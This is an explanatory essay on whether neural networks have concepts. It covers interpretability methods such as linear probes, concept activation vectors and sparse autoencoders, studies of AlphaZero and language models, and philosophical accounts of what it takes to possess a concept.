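# Whether AI systems have concepts, and how interpretability research tests for them

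## Neural networks, activations and the question of machine concepts

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies what happens inside trained neural networks. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, engineers design the training procedure but do not write down or choose what a network learns from it. A finished network may therefore sort photographs or play chess extremely well while its makers cannot say how. Many researchers have tried to explain how networks do these things by looking for concepts inside them, such as "striped" in a network that recognises animals, "king safety" in one that plays chess, or "flattery" in one that writes. It is an open question whether a network can have concepts, and what evidence from inside the network would bear on the matter.

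### Inside a picture classifier

A network that labels photographs of animals, for example, takes as input a list of numbers giving the strength of red, green and blue at each pixel. A photograph 200 pixels on a side gives 120,000 numbers. The list passes through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list from the one before by adding up the old numbers with different weights and then applying a simple rule, such as replacing every negative result with zero. The numbers a layer produces for a given photograph are its activations, and the unit that produces each one is a neuron. The final layer gives a score for each label, and the network's answer is the label with the highest score, such as "zebra". During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights over many labelled photographs until most of the answers are right, but nobody labels the layers in between.

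A list of numbers is also a point in space. If one layer had only two activations, every photograph would be a point on a sheet of graph paper. Photographs of striped things (shirts, awnings, tigers) might land at (4, 1) and (5, 2), and photographs picked at random might land at (1, 3) and (2, 5). A linear classifier separates two such groups with a straight line, which here could be the line where the two activations are equal. Subtracting the second activation from the first gives each photograph a "striped" score, which is 3 for both striped photographs and −2 and −3 for the others. An arrow at right angles to the line, pointing one step to the right for every step down, is a direction in activation space. Moving a point along the arrow raises its "striped" score, and moving it the opposite way lowers the score.

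Real layers have thousands of activations, so the line becomes a flat boundary in a space with thousands of dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, used such boundaries to represent human concepts. A person collects examples of the concept (about 30 pictures from a search engine were enough for some of their experiments) and a second set of random pictures. A linear classifier learns to tell the two sets apart by their activations, and the arrow perpendicular to its boundary is the concept activation vector, or CAV. "Concept vector" is a broader term for any direction that a researcher takes to represent a concept, however they found it. A probe is a small model, often a linear classifier like this one, that researchers train to predict some property of the input from the network's activations, without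 changing the network.

### Why researchers look for directions

A concept need not be a direction. The idea that it is one probably owes much of its popularity to a finding about words. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues examined a language network that turned each word into a list of numbers, and found that subtracting "queen" from "king" gave roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man". If that holds, the same direction leads from male words to their female counterparts, whatever else the words mean. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace the later enthusiasm for directions partly to this result. Directions are also practical, because researchers can measure how far a point lies along one and can shift the point along it. Such a shift is an intervention, which is a deliberate change to an input or to activations made to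 see what happens to the output.

The evidence is mixed. Lee and colleagues separate a strong hypothesis, that networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak one, that they represent some of them that way. The strong version has counterexamples, such as some language models' arrangement of the days of the week in a circle. The weak version has plenty of support but is hard to refute, since no single failure counts against it. Results also depend on how the researcher describes the concept. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached 99% when the researchers used it to distinguish "my" pieces from "yours". A researcher who had tried only the first description might have concluded that the network did not represent the board linearly.

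Most work on concepts therefore treats linearity as a working assumption. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) call it a strong assumption with a surprising amount of empirical support, and accept that they may miss concepts that are not linear.

An older approach was to study neurons one at a time. Many researchers gave it up after finding neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things, the most famous being one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Some now think they gave up too soon. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread those early examples. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that most neurons in a recent language model have one main function, and that a short written description of a neuron is enough to distinguish, with 95% accuracy,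 passages it responds to from random passages on which it stays inactive. Studying neurons is still compatible with the search for directions, because each neuron is itself a direction, the one along its own axis. The dispute is over which directions deserve attention.

### Language models and AlphaZero

A large language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Given "He is the", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, including "king". It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process.

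AlphaZero is a program that DeepMind built to play chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Its network takes a position and returns a probability for each possible move and an estimate of how the game will end. A tree search uses both to select which continuations to explore. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave the program only the rules and started it from random play. As it played against itself, they adjusted the network to bring its estimates closer to the actual results and its move probabilities closer to the choices of the search.

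AlphaZero is useful for studying concepts because it learned by self-play, without any human games. A picture classifier learns from labels that people chose, and a language model from text that people wrote, so human concepts inside either of them could be copies. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) chose to study AlphaZero because it trained without human games and plays better than any person. The network they examined has 20 main layers with 16,384 activations each.

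### Two pictures of humans and machines

Been Kim, who co-wrote the studies of concept activation vectors and of AlphaZero, has a doctorate from MIT and is now a senior staff research scientist at Google DeepMind. Kim writes on a personal homepage that the work aims to help humans communicate with complex models. The purpose of that communication has changed over the years, as two diagrams show.

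The first comes from the concept activation vector paper, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2018. Kim and colleagues describe the state of a network as a point in a space E_m, whose axes correspond to things like pixel values and activations. People work in a different space, E_h, whose axes correspond to human concepts. An interpretation is then a function g that carries points of the first space into the second:

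g : E_m → E_h

When g is linear, they call this linear interpretability. They accept that the translation may leave parts of the machine's space unexplained and will not cover every human concept.

This approach uses human concepts to assess the model, not the reverse. In a January 2019 interview with Quanta Magazine, *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think*, Kim called the method a "translator for humans" and pointed out that people describe a photograph by saying that there is a dog with puffy hair, not by listing the colour values of pixels 100 to 200. The goal was to understand a model well enough to use it safely, much as the owner of a chain saw can read the safety warnings without studying the engine. Kim's main example was a doctor who wants to know whether a cancer classifier relies on fused glands, a sign that doctors themselves look for, or on an irrelevant blue tint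 in the images.

By 2022 Kim had become less satisfied with explanation tools in general. Kim's essay *Been Kim*, which looks ahead to 2023, recounts embarrassing results, such as the finding that certain tools produce much the same explanations for an untrained network as for a trained one, which leaves it unclear what they were explaining. Kim proposed studying models as "complex aliens" with their own tendencies, the way other sciences study people. *Beyond interpretability*, the abstract of Kim's 2022 ICLR keynote, adds the goal of creating a language that would let people learn from AI and take inspiration from it.

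The second diagram, from that keynote, shows two overlapping regions, H for what humans represent and M for what machines represent. Schut and colleagues, including Kim, later spelled out the parts. The overlap, M∩H, is what both represent, H−M is what only humans represent, and M−H is what only machines represent. They criticize interpretability research for mostly trying to fit all of M into the overlap, and they think M−H is more valuable. On this view, when a model diagnoses cancer better than doctors do, doctors should learn the reasons behind its diagnoses.

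Kim's standard example of something in M−H is a move in Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program that had learned first from human games and then from self-play, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game was so odd that professional commentators at first took it for a mistake. Hassabis recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win. According to AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022), Kim gave the move as an example of what only machines represent, and said the purpose of a shared language is to enlarge the overlap between what humans and machines represent.

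Move 37 alone doesn't show that AlphaGo had a concept humans lack. Anyone can see the move and replay it, so if anything belonged to the machine alone, it was whatever general pattern led AlphaGo to choose it. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) says only that AlphaGo "may have had" such a concept, which nobody has yet understood. The move's rarity is also weak evidence, because a human played one given the same odds. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* puts the chance of a move like 37 at 1 in 10,000, and gives the same figure for move 78 of the fourth game, with which Lee beat the program.

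The 2022 diagram also assumes much more than the 2018 one. In the 2018 diagram, the machine's side contains only numbers, and concepts appear when a person translates them. The 2022 diagram puts items of the same kind as human concepts on the machine's side, so it makes sense to ask whether people and machines share any of them. Hewitt and colleagues themselves expect that many concepts that seem to lie in the overlap would, on careful inspection, turn out to differ between people and machines.

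Kim's later work has mostly followed the second picture. It includes an attempt to teach grandmasters AlphaZero's chess concepts and a later proposal to coin new words for concepts that people and models do not share.

### Five claims about one concept

Someone who says that a network "uses the concept of stripes to recognise zebras" is making several claims at once, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another. Some researchers are careful to separate such claims. McGrath and colleagues, for example, state that their probes measure a correlation between human concepts and AlphaZero's activations but show nothing about causes, and that whether a representation matches a person's own idea of the concept remains an open problem. The statement about the zebra classifier combines the following claims.

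1. The concept is *encoded*. A probe can read from the activations whether a photograph contains stripes. The later layers might ignore this information entirely.
2. The decision is *sensitive* to the concept. If a researcher moves the activations a tiny distance along the "striped" direction, the zebra score changes. Kim and colleagues designed their test, called TCAV, to measure this.
3. The network *uses* the concept. Its representation of stripes makes a causal difference to what it does with photographs. This is a stronger claim than sensitivity, because a network might respond to a push in some direction even if the stripes in real photographs never affect its answer by that route.
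4. The concept is the *same as the human one*. A direction that stood for parallel dark edges of any sort might sort every example correctly and still treat a shelf of books as striped. Philosophers, moreover, usually ask for more than correct sorting before they credit anyone with a concept.
5. People can *check* the other claims, which means that they could also discover them to be false. Hewitt and colleagues warn that researchers want to find human-like concepts in networks and are poor judges of whether they have done so.

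The fourth claim is false by definition for anything in M−H. The fifth is then harder to establish, because nobody starts with labelled examples of a concept that no human has.

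## What having a concept requires

A smoke alarm responds to smoke, but few people would say it has the concept of smoke. Philosophers call having a concept "concept possession", and they disagree about what it requires. Some require a skill, such as noticing one's own mistakes, while others require a certain internal organisation or the right connection to the things the concept is about. A system can meet one of these conditions and fail another, so whether neural networks have concepts depends partly on which condition matters.

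Four simple cases help to compare them. The first is a thermostat whose metal strip bends as it cools and switches on the heating at 20 degrees. The second is a pigeon that has learned to peck at pictures of trees. The third is a giant lookup table, which the philosopher Ned Block discussed in 1981. It holds a sensible conversation only because its makers stored a suitable reply to every possible input. The fourth is a small neural network that takes a chess position and returns 1 if White has the bishop pair and 0 if not. Each player starts with one bishop that moves only on light squares and one that moves only on dark squares. Keeping both when the opponent has lost one is usually a small advantage, because together they can reach the whole board.

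### Telling things apart

The least demanding condition is reliable discrimination. On this view, an animal has the concept of a tree if it can tell trees from other things, including in pictures it has never seen. Pigeons are good at this. In "Natural Concepts in Pigeons" (1976), Richard Herrnstein and colleagues taught pigeons to peck according to whether a picture contained a tree. Some pictures showed only part of a tree, or a tree far away, and others showed things that resemble trees, such as celery or a vine climbing a wall. The review "Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain" reports that pigeons have also learned to tell cubist paintings from impressionist ones and benign breast tissue from malignant. They need a lot of practice. In "Pigeons show how meta-control enables decision-making in an ambiguous world", the birds took an average of 142 sessions to learn to pick out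 pictures of cats and dogs, and ended with 87–88% accuracy.

Allen and Hauser (1991) argue in *Concept Attribution in Nonhuman Animals* that Herrnstein's experiments do not show that pigeons have the concept of a tree. They point out that his paper uses the word "concept" only in its title and in a remark about people. They give the example of the distributor, a part of a car engine. A person could learn to sort distributors from other parts by shape without knowing what a distributor does. That person can recognise a distributor, but cannot recognise something *as* a distributor. Someone who knows the part's function could accept one with an unfamiliar shape and reject a lookalike.

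Workers of one ant species carry dead nestmates to a refuse pile, and in normal conditions they rarely make mistakes. But they are responding to oleic acid, which corpses give off, and they will also carry off a living nestmate if a researcher puts the acid on it.

All four cases pass the discrimination test, and the thermostat's success is a good reason to think the test is too easy. A probe that reads a concept from a network's activations provides the same modest kind of evidence, because it shows only that the activations differ between examples of the concept and other inputs.

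### Noticing one's own mistakes

Allen (1999) proposed a stricter test in *Animal Concepts Revisited*. It is reasonable to credit an animal with the concept of a tree, on this proposal, if the animal

- systematically tells some trees from some other things,
- can detect some of its own mistakes in doing so, and
- can learn to do better as a result.

On this view, an animal can notice such a mistake only if it has a standard for what a tree is that doesn't depend on how things look at that moment. That standard is a good candidate for a concept. Allen treats the three criteria as good evidence of a concept but neither necessary nor sufficient for one, like blood on a suspect's socks in a murder case. Parellada (2021), in *Conceptual Analysis and Empirical Observations of Animal Minds*, thinks this is too modest and treats the criteria as a proposal about what an animal concept is.

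The 1991 paper had already described a way to look for such flexibility in wild vervet monkeys. A vervet mother recognises her infant's distress call and looks towards it. If the infant dies, researchers could play a recording of its call from a hidden loudspeaker. If a mother who saw the death ignores the call soon afterwards, she may be using what she learned by seeing the body to change how she responds to a sound. Allen and Hauser admit that a lack of response is hard to interpret, because she may not have heard the call.

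Donald Davidson set a much stricter requirement. He argued that someone who expects to find a coin in their pocket and finds none can be surprised only if they grasp that they believed something false. This requires the concept of belief, which he thought requires language, so he concluded that animals without language have no beliefs at all. Parellada notes that scientists who study animal behaviour widely reject the argument, though usually without engaging with it.

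The thermostat fails Allen's test. If someone puts a lamp beside it, the room will get cold and nothing in the thermostat will register the mistake. The lookup table can print "Sorry, that was a maple", but only because its makers stored that reply. Herrnstein's pigeons did improve, but the experimenters showed them which pecks were wrong by giving or withholding food. Similarly, during training, an outside procedure compares the bishop-pair network's answers with the correct ones and adjusts its weights. After training, the weights no longer change.

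Language models are harder to judge. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025), a philosophical review of interpretability findings, mentions evidence that some models represent their confidence in an answer, and describes such representations as "scattered and isolated checks". A model can also correct itself halfway through a reply, which looks like detecting an error, but whatever it learns from this normally lasts only as long as the conversation.

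### Drawing the right conclusions

A person who says that Tom is a bachelor, but sees no reason to conclude that Tom is unmarried, has not grasped the concept of a bachelor. On inferential-role accounts, having a concept largely consists in drawing the right conclusions with it. In *A Study of Concepts* (1992), Christopher Peacocke argues that the condition for possessing a concept distinguishes it from other concepts. To possess "and", for example, a thinker must find it compelling to move from two separate claims, p and q, to "p and q", and from "p and q" back to each of them. These steps must be compelling because of their form, whatever p and q are. The resulting distinctions between concepts are very fine. "Now" and "six o'clock" are different concepts even at six o'clock, since a person without a watch can think about the present moment without knowing the time.

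The requirement about form rules out a lookup table. Asked whether bachelors are married, the table returns "no", and it handles every similar question equally well. But each reply is stored in its own entry and can be changed without affecting the rest, so nothing in the table corresponds to the general pattern. Nobody could discover this from the conversation, because a person who reasons might give the same replies. This is perhaps the best argument for looking inside a system before concluding that it has concepts.

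The other cases fail more simply. The thermostat does only one thing when it is cold, and nothing in Herrnstein's experiment suggests that the pigeons expected trees to have roots. The bishop-pair network outputs a 1 and does nothing further with it. A chess player who has the concept also concludes that swapping a bishop for a knight would give up the advantage, and that clearing pawns out of the way would probably increase it. A network that plays whole games might use the bishop pair like this, but one that only detects it does not. The philosopher Florian Boge calls internal states that fall in between "functional concept proxies". According to Freiesleben (2023) in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, these play the inferential role of a concept in certain contexts but lack its meaning and its relations to other concepts.

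A well-known difficulty for inferential-role accounts is specifying which conclusions a thinker must be able to draw to have a concept. Davidson discussed a dog that chases a cat and barks up an oak, when the cat has gone up a maple. He argued that to believe the cat is in the tree, the dog would need many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow and need water, though there is no fixed list. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition*, few philosophers have found this convincing, partly because the same problem arises with other people. A botanist and a child, for example, draw very different conclusions about oaks. Jerry Fodor often complained that if every conclusion counted, no two people would share a concept. Neural networks raise the same difficulty, since a researcher who finds some of the expected connections between a model's representations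 has no agreed way to tell whether they are enough for the model to have the concept.

### Recombining thoughts

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans argued that thoughts have parts, which a thinker can combine in new ways. Someone who can think that Ann is tall and that Ben is happy can also think that Ann is happy. In general, anyone who can think "a is F" and "b is G" can also think "a is G". Evans called this the generality constraint. Thinking that Ann is tall draws on two abilities, one for thinking about Ann and one for thinking of things as tall, and the thinker can use both in other thoughts. Ten abilities of each kind are enough for a hundred thoughts, whereas a lookup table would need a separate entry for each thought.

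The bishop-pair network fails this condition. Its output represents that White has both bishops, but no part of the output stands for White or for having both bishops, so the network cannot represent that Black has them. The thermostat also fails. Pigeons might meet the condition, but experiments that reward a peck for "tree" do not test whether the birds can combine "tree" with anything else.

Evans's constraint may be too strong. *The generality of particular thought* objects to two arguments for the strong version and defends a weaker version. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elisabeth Camp credits some animals with concepts because they can recombine their representations and use them when no stimulus prompts it, even though their thought lacks the structure of sentences. Shea (2022) also stresses unprompted thinking and says that most research neglects it because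 experiments usually give people something to respond to. Quilty-Dunn, however, argues that concepts need not be independent of stimuli.

Directions in activation space seem well suited to recombination, because a network can add them together. Beckmann and Queloz give the example of a text about the Matterhorn, which might produce activations that point partly along "tallness", partly along "symmetry" and partly along "peak". But addition alone is not enough. Suppose a network represents a red square and a blue circle as

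red + square + blue + circle.

If a network represented a scene by adding together vectors for its colours and shapes, a red square and a blue circle would give the same sum as a blue square and a red circle, so the network could not tell the two scenes apart. Language models can avoid this because they compute separate activations for each token and can copy information from one token to another. For example, a model can add information about "red" to its activations for "square". Experiments are needed to find out whether a given model does this for arbitrary combinations of things and properties.

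### Being about the right things

None of the conditions so far concerns what a concept refers to. In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975), Hilary Putnam imagined a distant planet, Twin Earth, where the lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, a person on Earth and a double on Twin Earth could have been internally alike in every relevant respect, yet the person on Earth used "water" to refer to H₂O and the double used it to refer to the other liquid. If Putnam is right, what a concept refers to depends partly on the thinker's surroundings, so researchers could not always determine it from a model's activations alone.

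Fodor made reference central to having a concept. In *Concepts: Where Cognitive Science Went Wrong* (1998) and earlier books, he held that having a concept means having a mental representation with the right lawlike connection to a property in the world. Quilty-Dunn, who defends a similar view, says that concepts on this account "require no particular mental abilities". An obvious problem is that people make mistakes. On a dark night a cow may cause someone to think "horse", but "horse" does not mean "horse or cow on a dark night". Fodor answered that cows cause the thought only because horses do, and not the other way round. As Grush explains in *Understanding Evans*, Evans argued that a causal connection with an object is not enough to make a belief be about that object.

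Of the conditions, the thermostat comes closest to meeting this one, because temperature causes its strip to bend. It is less clear whether the bend represents the temperature of the room or only that of the strip. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) similarly ask what makes a network's representation stand for cats, as opposed to dogs or cat-shaped things. One answer is that a representation stands for whatever it has the function of tracking. The thermostat's makers put the strip there to track the room's temperature, so when a lamp warms the strip, the bend misrepresents the room's temperature.

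The Twin Earth thought experiment can be adapted to the bishop-pair network. In a variant of chess where the pieces that start on the bishops' squares move like knights, the same network, with the same weights, would detect pairs of those pieces just as well. If the network represents bishops rather than these pieces, that must be because its makers trained it on ordinary chess.

### The argument that language models lack concepts

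Many critics of language models rely on the idea that concepts need a connection to the world. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this idea in 2020 with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, exchange messages through an underwater cable. An intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and starts to answer in place of one of them. It can manage small talk. But when the other speaker is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words with bears or sticks.

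1. Having the concept of a bear requires a connection to bears.
2. The connection must run through the thinker's own perception or action.
3. A language model has only text, so it has no such perception or action.

It follows that a language model does not have the concept of a bear, whatever it writes about them.

Defenders of inferential role reject premise 1. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, for example, argued in 2022 that much of a word's meaning lies in how it relates to other words. Text is full of evidence about such relations. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) traces the idea behind word vectors to the linguists' hypothesis that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. This reply works well for "and" or "bachelor" but is less convincing for "bear", because a pattern of relations can fit more than one set of things. If a system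 has only the information that A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C, the letters could stand for melons, oranges and grapes, or for elephants, dogs and mice. More relations narrow the possibilities, but it is not obvious that they ever leave only one.

Premise 2 looks too strict even for people. Putnam said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because other members of his community could tell them apart. Perhaps a language model's words get their reference in the same way, from the people who wrote its training text. But a person who picks up a word from others normally intends to use it as they do, and it is unclear whether a model has any such intention. Evans's view raises another difficulty. Sainsbury (2025) explains that Evans thought it is easy to become able to refer to someone by name, but intellectually demanding to think about that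 person. On that view, a model's word "elm" could refer to elms without the model having the concept.

Premise 3 is out of date for models that also take images as input. It is doubtful for text-only models too, because people wrote the text partly in response to the world, and it carries traces of the world as a result. Othello-GPT, a network trained on records of the board game, was never shown a board or taught the rules. Beckmann and Queloz recount that researchers nevertheless found the state of the board in its activations. When they altered the representation of a disc, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. This does not refute the argument about bears, because Othello is a closed world with 64 squares, and a record of the moves fully determines the position. The same is true of chess, and AlphaZero learned by playing the game, so the argument from missing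 connections has little force against AlphaZero, even if it succeeds against language models.

### What Beckmann and Queloz find inside

Beckmann and Queloz accept that language models do some things by memorising, much as a lookup table would. But they think evidence from inside the models rules out the view that models only memorise. A person's concept of a particular bridge brings together many ways of encountering it, such as photographs, nicknames and descriptions in different languages. On their account, a model has something that works like a concept if it brings such inputs together under one internal representation.

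The main example comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 language model made by Anthropic. Adly Templeton and colleagues studied it with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and usually label them afterwards. One feature became active when the model received text that mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages, or a picture of the bridge. It reached its highest values only for the Golden Gate Bridge and responded more weakly to similar bridges and other sights in San Francisco, which suggests that it was not a feature for bridges or famous landmarks in general.

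The researchers then fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form. Claude normally replied that it had none, but now it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", and described its towers and cables. Beckmann and Queloz take this to show that the model actively exploits the feature to produce its output. The experiment does show that the feature can drive the output, but it is weaker evidence about how the model answers an ordinary question about San Francisco, because ten times the maximum is far outside the feature's normal range.

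Many philosophers think that a concept must allow for mistakes, such as Claude's claim to be the bridge. There has to be a difference between applying a concept and applying it correctly. On this point, Beckmann and Queloz draw on Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, who argue that training gives a model's internal states functions, much as natural selection gave the heart the function of pumping blood. If training preserved a state because it tracked the bridge, then it is an error for that state to become active for something else.

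Other evidence concerns inferential role. When a prompt asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the words "plays" and "sport" activate Claude 3.5's representations of several sports. The name separately increases the activation of "basketball" and suppresses the alternatives. These connections differ from entries in a lookup table because they link representations that the model also uses elsewhere.

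Beckmann and Queloz call a language model a "motley mix" of good and bad mechanisms that run side by side. To add 36 and 59, for instance, one part of Claude 3.5 estimates that the answer is around 92 while others work out its last digit, and together they arrive at 95. In logic puzzles, researchers found a mechanism that correctly follows the form of an argument, but other mechanisms that respond to whether the premises sound plausible sometimes override it. On Peacocke's account, a thinker who has the concept accepts an inference because of its form. A model of this kind may do so for one sentence and go by plausibility for the next, so it may be more accurate to say that it has the concept on some occasions than to give a yes or no answer.

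### Human and non-human concepts

Freiesleben addresses the narrower question of when part of a network represents a concept, and gives two requirements. The part must become active when the network receives an instance of the concept, and removing or changing that part must remove or change the concept's role in the network's predictions. Freiesleben defines a human concept as one that at least one person uses and can communicate about effectively, so a machine's concept becomes a human one as soon as a single person learns it.

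Freiesleben finds mixed evidence on whether networks learn human concepts. Engineers routinely adapt a network trained on one set of pictures to a new task with little extra data, which would hardly work if the network had learned only quirks of the original pictures. But adding noise too faint to see to a photograph of a panda can make a classifier call it a gibbon, a mistake that a network relying only on human concepts would not make. Freiesleben follows Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who concluded in 2019 that networks learn both human concepts and reliable patterns that people do not use. For example, a certain texture may be an excellent sign of a sweater, though people go by the shape. Freiesleben guesses that useful non-human concepts outnumber useful human ones.

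The claim that single units store human concepts has weaker support. David Bau and colleagues tested it in 2017 by comparing the area of an image that activates a unit with the area that people had marked as showing a concept, such as an airplane. Their score divides the overlap of the two areas by the total area they cover. Two areas of 100 pixels each that share 46 pixels score 46/154, or about 0.3, roughly the best score among the examples they showed. They counted a unit as a concept detector if it scored at least 0.04, which two such areas reach by sharing only 8 pixels. In one network, as many as 37 units qualified as airplane detectors. In later work, removing units lowered accuracy on the relevant class by only about 8% on average, though by 50% in one case. Freiesleben concludes that the units mostly fail the second requirement.

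Tigges, Kowal and colleagues found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026) that a short description of a neuron is enough to separate passages it responds to from random ones. This does not settle the matter, because it concerns when neurons become active, while Freiesleben's main objection concerns what happens without them. The objection also does not count against directions that combine many units, and Freiesleben leaves open the possibility that networks store human concepts this way.

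### Four working definitions

Researchers who study networks usually adopt a working definition of "concept" that lets them measure it, rather than choosing between philosophical theories. Kim and colleagues, who introduced concept activation vectors, use a set of examples to stand for a concept. McGrath and colleagues define a concept as a function that assigns a number to each input. Schut and colleagues define it as a unit of knowledge that one can teach to another person or machine to help with a task, and that contains nothing irrelevant. *Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a hidden variable in the process that produces text. The bishop pair in chess, for example, would be quite a different thing under each definition.

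| Working definition | What the bishop pair is |
|---|---|
| Set of examples | Some positions in which White has both bishops, with other positions for contrast |
| Function from input to number | A rule that assigns 1 to every position in which White has both bishops and 0 to every other |
| Minimal unit of knowledge that can be taught | What a student must learn, and no more, to play better when the bishop pair matters |
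| Hidden variable behind the data | An unstated yes-or-no fact that affects what a commentator writes about the game |

A set of examples captures discrimination and little else. It also leaves open which concept the examples represent. Freiesleben mentions that if basketballs are the only orange things in a collection, the resulting vector might stand for "orange". Similarly, chess players lose bishops as a game goes on, so positions with the bishop pair tend to come from earlier in the game and have more pieces on the board. A vector that separates them from random positions could partly stand for "early in the game". One advantage of examples is that people can collect them for concepts they cannot define, such as "striped", though not for those in M−H, which only machines have.

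A function removes the ambiguity because it specifies the right answer for every possible position, including ones that never occur in practice. For example, it must give an answer for a player who has promoted a pawn and now has two bishops on squares of the same colour. This provides the standard of correctness that philosophers ask for, although the standard comes from the researcher who wrote the function, not from the network. A function cannot capture Peacocke's fine distinctions. "White has a bishop on each colour" and "White has one bishop that could reach the corner a1 on an empty board and another that could reach h1" are the same function because they give the same number for every position, but a beginner could easily understand one and not the other. Defining a concept as a function also does not specify what it takes to have the concept, since even a thermostat computes a function.

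The definition by teaching comes closest to inferential role, because it depends on what someone can do with a concept. It also gives a reason to exclude the lookup table, since a million memorised positions with the best move in each would hardly be a minimal unit of knowledge, even if they improved a student's play. It suits M−H best of the four definitions, because the teacher need not start with labelled examples or a formula. It is weakest on reference, because a student who plays better after a lesson may not have learned the concept the teacher had. For example, a student might win more games after a lesson on the bishop pair because they simply learned to avoid exchanging pieces.

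Liu and colleagues' definition builds in a connection to the data. Each concept is a variable with a limited number of values, such as past or present for tense, and the combined values give rise to the text. They prove that under certain conditions a language model's activations f(x) for a text x are approximately

f(x) ≈ A·ℓ(x) + b,

where ℓ(x) lists the logarithm of the probability of each value of each concept, given the text, and A and b are constants. If "The film was dull" makes a negative opinion 98% likely, then ℓ(x) contains −0.02 for "negative" and −3.9 for "positive". The activations thus mix together estimates of which concepts apply, and such estimates can be wrong, as philosophers require. One of the conditions is that the text almost settles the value of every concept. Plenty of ordinary text does not, since "Great, another meeting" could be sincere or sarcastic.

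The definition also partly meets Evans's constraint, because formally any value of one variable can occur with any value of another. Three yes-or-no concepts, for example, allow eight combinations. But a list of values does not show which thing has which property, so it has the same problem as the red square and the blue circle. The definition also excludes M−H, because Liu and colleagues count a variable as a concept only if people can interpret it. On their definition, a machine could not have a concept that people cannot understand.

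## Whether a concept can be read from a model's activations

Defining the bishop pair as a function lets a computer label a hundred thousand chess positions without human help. Researchers need that many labels to train probes, which supply much of the evidence that networks encode human concepts. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) calls the basic idea of probing simple but warns that the method has various limitations. Most of these limitations concern how to interpret a high or low score.

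### Training a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether one layer of AlphaZero's network encodes the bishop pair. They collect some positions and use the function to label each one 1 or 0. They then run the positions through the network and record the layer's 16,384 activations each time. The probe has to predict the label from the activations. A linear probe does this with a weighted sum,

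g(z) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b,

where the z's are the activations, the w's are the probe's weights and b is a constant. For a yes-or-no concept, a further step squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1, so that a sum of 2 becomes 0.88.

McGrath and colleagues chose the weights that minimise

average of (g(z) − c)² + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + …),

where c is the correct value of the concept. The squared term grows as the predictions get worse. The other term is an L1 penalty, which puts a price on weights. If λ is 0.01, for example, a weight of 0.5 costs 0.005, so it is worth having only if it lowers the average squared error by more than that. As a result, many weights end up at exactly zero, which is why researchers call such a probe sparse. Without a penalty, a probe with 16,384 weights could easily fit accidents of the positions it trained on. McGrath and colleagues tried a few values of λ for each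 probe and used a separate set of positions to choose between them.

The last step is to score the probe on positions that it has never seen. For yes-or-no concepts, McGrath and colleagues used equal numbers of positive and negative examples and rescaled the accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1. An accuracy of 90% becomes a score of 0.8. For concepts that take many values, such as how freely the pieces can move, they used

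r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the mean).

If the correct values are 1, 2 and 3 and the probe predicts 1.5, 2 and 2.5, the squared errors add up to 0.5 and the correct values' squared distances from their mean add up to 2, so r² is 0.75. A probe that always predicted the mean would score 0.

### What to compare the score with

A high probe score may be no evidence of what a network has learned. AlphaZero's input records which of the 64 squares hold each kind of piece. A linear probe can count a player's bishops by adding up the entries for them, and a player with two bishops nearly always has one on each colour. The probe could therefore detect the bishop pair almost perfectly from the raw board, before the network has processed it.

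For this reason, McGrath and colleagues also trained probes on the raw input and on the activations of a network with random weights. They included the random network because even an untrained layer turns the input into thousands of new combinations, some of which may happen to be useful to a probe. Only a score above both baselines is evidence of something the network learned in training.

A linear probe can score higher on a layer's activations than on the raw input, even though no layer can contain more information about a position than the position itself. Information can be present but hard to use. An encrypted photograph, for example, contains as much information as the original, but nobody could recognise a zebra in it. A linear probe measures how much of the information can be recovered by weighting numbers and adding them up. When the score rises from one layer to the next, the network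 has put the concept into a form that is easier to recover this way.

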